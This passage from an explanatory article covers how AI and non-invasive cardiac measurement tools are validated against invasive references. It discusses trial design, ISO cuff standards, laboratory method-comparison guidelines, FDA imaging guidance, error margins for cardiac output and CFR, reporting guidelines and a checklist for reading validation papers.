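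A trial can fail even if the software's measurements correlate closely with the invasive ones. Suppose wire FFR averages 0.84 in a group of patients, with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 34% of them have an FFR at or below the treatment cut-off of 0.80. If software read exactly 0.03 lower in everyone, the correlation would be perfect, but 46% would fall at or below the cut-off, and doctors would treat a third more patients.

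The result also depends on what the software is compared with. FAVOR III China compared QFR with angiography alone in 3,825 patients. After a year, events had occurred in 5.8% of the QFR group and 8.8% of the angiography group, according to *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment*. The trial used QFR software from a different company, so the comparison with the European trial isn't exact. Still, an imprecise measurement can guide treatment better than a doctor's visual assessment but less well than a pressure wire.

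A more sensitive trial would measure every patient both ways and randomise only those in whom the methods disagree. If they disagreed in 15% of patients, the trial would need to randomise about one-fortieth as many people, and measure about one-seventh as many, as a trial that randomised everyone to detect the same harm. It would also show whether those patients did better when treated according to the software or the wire. Andersen, Sejr-Hansen and colleagues considered this approach for QFR but preferred to compare whole strategies, because having the software available might also change which narrowings doctors measure and how well they treat them.

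## Sample sizes, acceptance limits and reporting in standards and published studies

Standards bodies wrote rules for blood pressure cuffs and laboratory tests long before AI measurements existed, and many of those rules would also suit AI measurements. For CFR, though, there seems to be no agreed limit on acceptable error, so researchers have to choose their own margin.

### Blood pressure cuffs

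An automatic cuff estimates blood pressure from outside the body, while a catheter in an artery can measure it directly. ISO 81060-2 is the international standard for testing automatic cuffs. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2018), in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Non-invasive Sphygmomanometers* (2021) reproduces the full text.

For the reference measurement, most manufacturers use trained observers who listen to the artery with a stethoscope. The alternative is an arterial catheter, but researchers should not insert one just to test a cuff, so they recruit patients who already need one.

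| ISO 81060-2 requirement | Stethoscope reference | Arterial catheter reference |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least 85 | At least 15 |
| Valid readings | At least 255, normally 3 per person | At least 150, no more than 10 per person |
| Mean error | Within ±5.0 mmHg | Within ±5.0 mmHg |
| Standard deviation of the errors | No more than 8.0 mmHg | No more than 8.0 mmHg |
| Extra limit on each person's average error | Yes | No |
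| Systolic readings of 100 mmHg or less | At least 5% | At least 10% |
| Systolic readings of 160 mmHg or more | At least 5% | At least 10% |

These margins are wide enough that an unbiased cuff can pass with limits of agreement of about ±16 mmHg. The extra limit in the stethoscope column applies to the standard deviation of people's average errors. It gets stricter as the bias grows, falling from 6.95 mmHg when the mean error is zero to about 4.8 mmHg when it is 5 mmHg. At these limits, an estimated 85% of people have an average error within 10 mmHg.

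The figure of 85 people comes from an American committee's work in 1987 and corresponds to a 98% confidence level and 95% power. The minimum of 15 patients for comparisons with a catheter is much less demanding, even with 150 readings. If errors in the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, those readings provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. With a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the 95% confidence interval for the mean error would extend about 3.3 mmHg either side of the estimate. ISO applies its limit only to the estimate, so a cuff with a measured mean error of 4 mmHg passes even though its true mean error could be above 7 mmHg.

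ISO also allows for beat-to-beat changes in the arterial pressure measured by the catheter. Researchers record this pressure for at least 30 seconds and calculate its mean and standard deviation. A cuff reading within one standard deviation of the mean counts as having no error, and the error of any other reading is its difference from the nearer edge of that band. In the standard's example, the band for diastolic pressure runs from 73 to 82 mmHg. A cuff reading of 76 mmHg has an error of 0, and a reading of 70 mmHg has an error of −3 mmHg, although it is 7.5 mmHg below the middle of the band.

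This allowance makes the 8 mmHg limit easier to meet. Suppose the differences between a cuff and the arterial mean are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the band extends 4.5 mmHg on either side. The errors that ISO counts then have a standard deviation of 6.8 mmHg, so the cuff passes. This figure is not directly comparable with the standard deviation from an ordinary Bland-Altman analysis.

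When the reference is a stethoscope, much of the work goes into controlling its error. Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues explain the procedure for the European Society of Hypertension in *Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies*. Before the study, the observers take 50 simultaneous readings without seeing each other's results. At least 45 pairs must agree within 5 mmHg and 48 within 10 mmHg. During the study, researchers normally exclude anyone whose reference systolic pressure varies by more than 12 mmHg. A similar rule for CFR would limit how far two complete thermodilution readings in one patient may differ. With bolus injections, it would exclude many patients.

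Stergiou and colleagues want manufacturers of marketed devices to register validation studies in advance, so that failed tests cannot be hidden. They also warn that protocol violations and incomplete reports are common and that peer reviewers often miss them.

ISO's 2024 amendment, *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers*, bars researchers from using the same person twice in a study. A draft fourth edition of the standard was open for comment until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2026).

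ISO 81060-2 applies only to cuffs that take intermittent readings. ISO 81060-3, published in 2022, covers continuous monitors. *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation* reviews devices that estimate pressure from how the pulse travels. The review found no published study that had followed ISO 81060-3, and only two of the studies it tabulated had enough participants to meet ISO 81060-2. About 68% of the tabulated studies used an automatic cuff as the reference, although ISO 81060-2 calls for trained observers or an arterial catheter.

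### Laboratory tests

Hospital laboratories often compare two ways of measuring the same substance in blood. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) guideline EP09 covers such comparisons. According to *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*, the 2013 version recommended at least 100 samples for a manufacturer's validation study. The usual minimum for a laboratory that only checks a manufacturer's claims is 40 samples.

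CLSI withdrew that version in January 2018. *CLSI Document EP09 Correction* (Adams, 2018) lists the reasons, which include examples that readers could not reproduce and an incomplete formula for the confidence interval of the bias at medical decision points. A corrected version, *Measurement Procedure Comparison and Bias Estimation Using Patient Samples* (Budd, 2018), came out that June.

EP09 explains how to estimate bias but does not set one acceptable bias for all tests, because that depends on the substance measured and its medical use. CLSI's *Measurement Procedure Comparison in the Clinical Lab* states that the comparison method should ideally have lower uncertainty than the method under test, and that averaging repeated readings can help achieve this.

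Bolus thermodilution is a poor reference by that rule. If the software has an error of 0.3, a bolus reading with an error of 0.96 is more than three times as uncertain. Reducing the bolus error to 0.3 by averaging would take at least ten complete measurements per patient, or more than 60 saline injections. Continuous thermodilution has an error of about 0.3, so two readings would be enough.

A related CLSI guideline, EP21, covers the total difference between two methods, not just the bias. An essay on Westgard, a website for laboratory staff, explains that EP21 requires at least 40 samples to estimate the range containing the central 95% of differences without assuming a normal distribution, because each 2.5% tail then contains one sample. By the same rule, the central 99% requires at least 200 samples, and 12 patients are enough to estimate only the central 83%. EP21 recommends about 120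 samples for a typical study because one extreme value can change the result a lot when there are only 40.

### Software that measures images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals more directly with AI measurements. Its *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) makes non-binding recommendations for software that calculates numbers from medical images.

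The FDA asks manufacturers to choose a reference, a statistical measure such as limits of agreement, and acceptance criteria suited to the intended use, then collect the data and compare the results with those preset criteria. They should also report the uncertainty across the whole range of values, preferably on the screen and in the units of the measurement.

The guidance does not set a minimum number of patients or a general margin. Its only example is a bias below 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 mm, measured against objects of known size. The FDA says these objects are simplified and probably can't replace patient data for fully automatic software. It expects more thorough testing of automatic software because doctors have fewer chances to notice a gross error.

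The FDA also warns that uncertainty measured under controlled conditions is likely to be smaller than in clinical use. PUNCH's intervals were already too narrow in simulated cases, so they would probably fail to contain the true value more often in patients.

The guidance does not cover clinical validation. In the FDA's example, it covers software that measures how much an artery has narrowed, but not linking that narrowing to the patient's risk of a cardiac event. A manufacturer could therefore follow every recommendation and still not know whether patients do better when doctors use the software.

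### The 30% rule for cardiac output

The best-known margin in heart monitoring comes from Critchley and Critchley (1999), in *A meta-analysis of studies using bias and precision statistics to compare cardiac output measurement techniques*. They proposed accepting a new method if its limits of agreement with the reference are no wider than ±30% of the average cardiac output:

percentage error = 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ mean cardiac output

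They started from the error of the reference. Thermodilution readings of cardiac output were usually within about 20% of the true value, and they thought a new method should be at least as good. Independent errors combine as squares:

√(20² + 20²) = 28.3%

They rounded this to 30%. The rule therefore makes sense only if the reference has an error of about 20%. The next table shows how large an error a new method could have and still pass if the reference's error were smaller or larger.

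| Error of the reference (95% range) | Largest error of the new method that passes |
|---|---|
| ±5% | ±30% |
| ±10% | ±28% |
| ±20% | ±22% |
| ±30% | None |

The rule accepts a method with errors 50% larger than Critchley and Critchley intended when the reference is very precise, but even a perfect method barely passes when the reference is poor. In *Bench-to-bedside review*, Cecconi and colleagues (2009) therefore urged researchers to measure the reference's precision in each study instead of assuming it.

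Another objection is that hardly any devices pass. Peyton and Chong (2010), in *Minimally invasive measurement of cardiac output during surgery and critical care*, pooled studies of four less invasive techniques, found average percentage errors of 41% to 45%, and suggested that 45% was a more realistic expectation. That figure fairly describes what the devices can do, but it is a weak reason to call them good enough, because whether a doctor can safely act on a reading that is 45% out doesn't depend on how many competing devices do as badly.

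The percentage error leaves out the bias, so a device that always read 2 litres per minute too high could pass. With 12 patients, an estimated percentage error of 30% is compatible with a true value from about 21% to 51%.

Stroke volume is cardiac output divided by heart rate, so the rule can be roughly applied to the model that Bikia and colleagues tested in 24 patients. The model's percentage error was about 49%.

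### A margin for CFR

Nobody appears to have set an equivalent margin for CFR. PUNCH's percentage error against bolus thermodilution was about 44% in the first 12 patients and 38% in the later 20. Both would fail the 30% rule, but that rule was designed for a different quantity with a different reference.

Applying Critchley and Critchley's reasoning to CFR gives much wider limits of agreement for bolus than for continuous thermodilution. If two equally precise methods each had the bolus error of 0.96, their limits of agreement would be about ±2.7, so one method could give a CFR of 1.3 where the other gave 4.0. With the continuous error of 0.3, the limits would be ±0.83, or about 32% of the average reading.

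The other approach is to start from the medical decision. The two common cut-offs, 2.0 and 2.5, are 0.5 apart, so doctors might reasonably want the software to be within 0.5 of the true value. A single continuous reading has an error of about ±0.6, which exceeds that margin. If the reference is the average of two continuous readings, perfect software could meet the margin, but software with a random error above about 0.14 would still fail. To use a margin this strict, researchers would need to measure the catheter's error and subtract it, instead of comparing the raw limits with 0.5.

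A sensible compromise might be to set one margin for the software's own error and plan repeat catheter readings to estimate that error. Researchers would still have to justify the margin, but readers could at least see where it came from.

FFR has no universal margin either, but this matters less because FFR is repeatable and has a widely used treatment threshold. Large trials have tested some of the programs directly.

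### How published studies measure up

Researchers don't agree on a target for filling pressure, which makes studies hard to pool. Murray and colleagues planned to pool the ultrasound studies that used a catheter as the reference if they covered at least three independent groups of patients with the same threshold and reported enough about their uncertainty. Five of the 14 studies in the review used mainly invasive references, but they did not meet these conditions.

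| Study | Patients in the invasive test | Pressure that counted as raised | Main result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey (2021) | 84 | Above 15 mmHg (wedge, or ventricular pressure before the atrium contracts) | AUC 0.88 | Not reported |
| Gruca (2023) | 194 | 15 mmHg or more (end-diastolic) | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 77% | Not reported |
| Xu (2024) | About 46, in each of 20 random splits | Above 20 mmHg (end-diastolic) | AUC 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.80 |
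| Khan (2026) | 250 | Above 15 mmHg (wedge, or before the atrium contracts) or above 16 (end-diastolic) | AUC 0.87 | Not reported |
| Nakamura (2026) | 335 | 18 mmHg or more (wedge) | AUC 0.84 (better of two models) | 0.79 to 0.89 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with raised pressure than to one without. Like Spearman's ρ, it measures only how well the software ranks patients.

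A patient with an end-diastolic pressure of 18 mmHg would count as having raised pressure in Gruca's and Khan's studies but not in Xu's. The AUCs are therefore based on different definitions of raised pressure. Three of the five studies gave no confidence interval for their main result. If half of Pandey's 84 patients had raised pressure, the confidence interval for the study's AUC of 0.88 would be roughly 0.81 to 0.96, which includes the results of Khan and Nakamura.

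How a study treats uncertain cases can matter as much as the threshold. Gruca's software classified 79% of the 194 patients correctly. When the researchers let it label 37 borderline cases uncertain, to match the number the standard guideline could not classify, accuracy rose to 87%. Matching the numbers makes the comparison with the guideline fairer, but readers need both accuracy figures.

Reporting is no better in agreement studies. *Comparing methods of clinical measurement* (Mantha and colleagues, 2000) and *Reporting of method comparison studies* (Abu-Arafeh, Jordan and Drummond, 2016) reviewed papers in anaesthesia journals and found that few stated an acceptable difference in advance or gave confidence intervals for the limits of agreement. Bland and Altman recommended both in 1986, but this advice spread much more slowly than their plot.

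Without a margin, two groups can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Bland and Altman compared an observer's blood pressure readings with a machine's in 85 people and decided the limits of agreement were too wide. Silveira and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the two methods might be interchangeable after correcting for the bias. The differences had a standard deviation of nearly 20 mmHg, more than twice what ISO allows, so Bland and Altman's conclusion is safer.

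Small test sets also weaken claims that one program is better than another. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 covered image classification and 221 covered segmentation, which means outlining structures in images. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

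They then estimated how likely it was that each new method was not really better than the runner-up.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of the test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median improvement claimed | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (overlap score) |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

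An accuracy gain of 0.01 on 500 images is a difference of five images. Suppose two programs give different answers on 45 of the images, with the new one right on 25 and the old one right on 20. The chance that the new program is no better is still almost one in four. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting an improvement this small would take at least eight times as many images in classification and ten times as many in segmentation.

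The estimates depend on how often two programs succeed on the same images, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other datasets, and their conclusions held when they varied those values. Their calculation accounts only for chance, so false claims would be even more likely if researchers tried several versions of a program on the same test images and reported the best.

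These papers mostly compare programs with each other rather than with a catheter, so their percentages do not transfer directly to CFR. The same reasoning still applies when a company claims its program agrees with the catheter slightly better than a rival's, especially if each result comes from a few dozen patients.

### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines set out what researchers should include in their papers. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, are the best fit for comparisons such as PUNCH's. Under GRRAS, researchers should explain how they chose the sample size and selected the patients, and state whether they took the measurements independently. They should also report agreement with a measure of its uncertainty and discuss what the result means in practice.

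The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) was published in 2020 and updated in 2024. It lists what researchers should report about the data, the model and its training, including how they separated training patients from test patients. It also covers the choice of reference, the sample size, tests on outside data and analysis of the model's errors.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends an older guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies. It adds or modifies 18 items, which cover the datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and whether the software works less well for some groups of people. It suits software that classifies patients, such as a program that reports only whether FFR is above 0.80.

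None of the three sets a minimum number of patients or a maximum acceptable error. A paper could follow all of them and still describe a study of 12 patients from one hospital, but readers would see the study's weaknesses much more easily.

### A checklist for reading a validation paper

1. What did the software measure, and which reference did the researchers use? For CFR, check whether it was bolus or continuous thermodilution.
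2. Did they repeat the reference measurement in the same patients?
3. Did they choose an acceptable difference before comparing the readings, and explain why?
4. How many patients were there, as opposed to vessels, readings or images? How many had values near the treatment cut-off?
5. Does the paper give the bias and limits of agreement with confidence intervals, or only a correlation, an AUC or a p-value?
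6. Does agreement change between low and high values? If the researchers used Deming regression, where did δ come from?
7. How many patients did they exclude, and how often did the software fail or give an uncertain answer?
8. Did the test patients come from hospitals that supplied no training data? Did the researchers fix the software in advance and hide the catheter readings from the people who operated it?
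9. Who paid for the study, and has an independent group repeated it?
10. Has a randomised trial followed patients whose doctors used this program, and not just a similar one?
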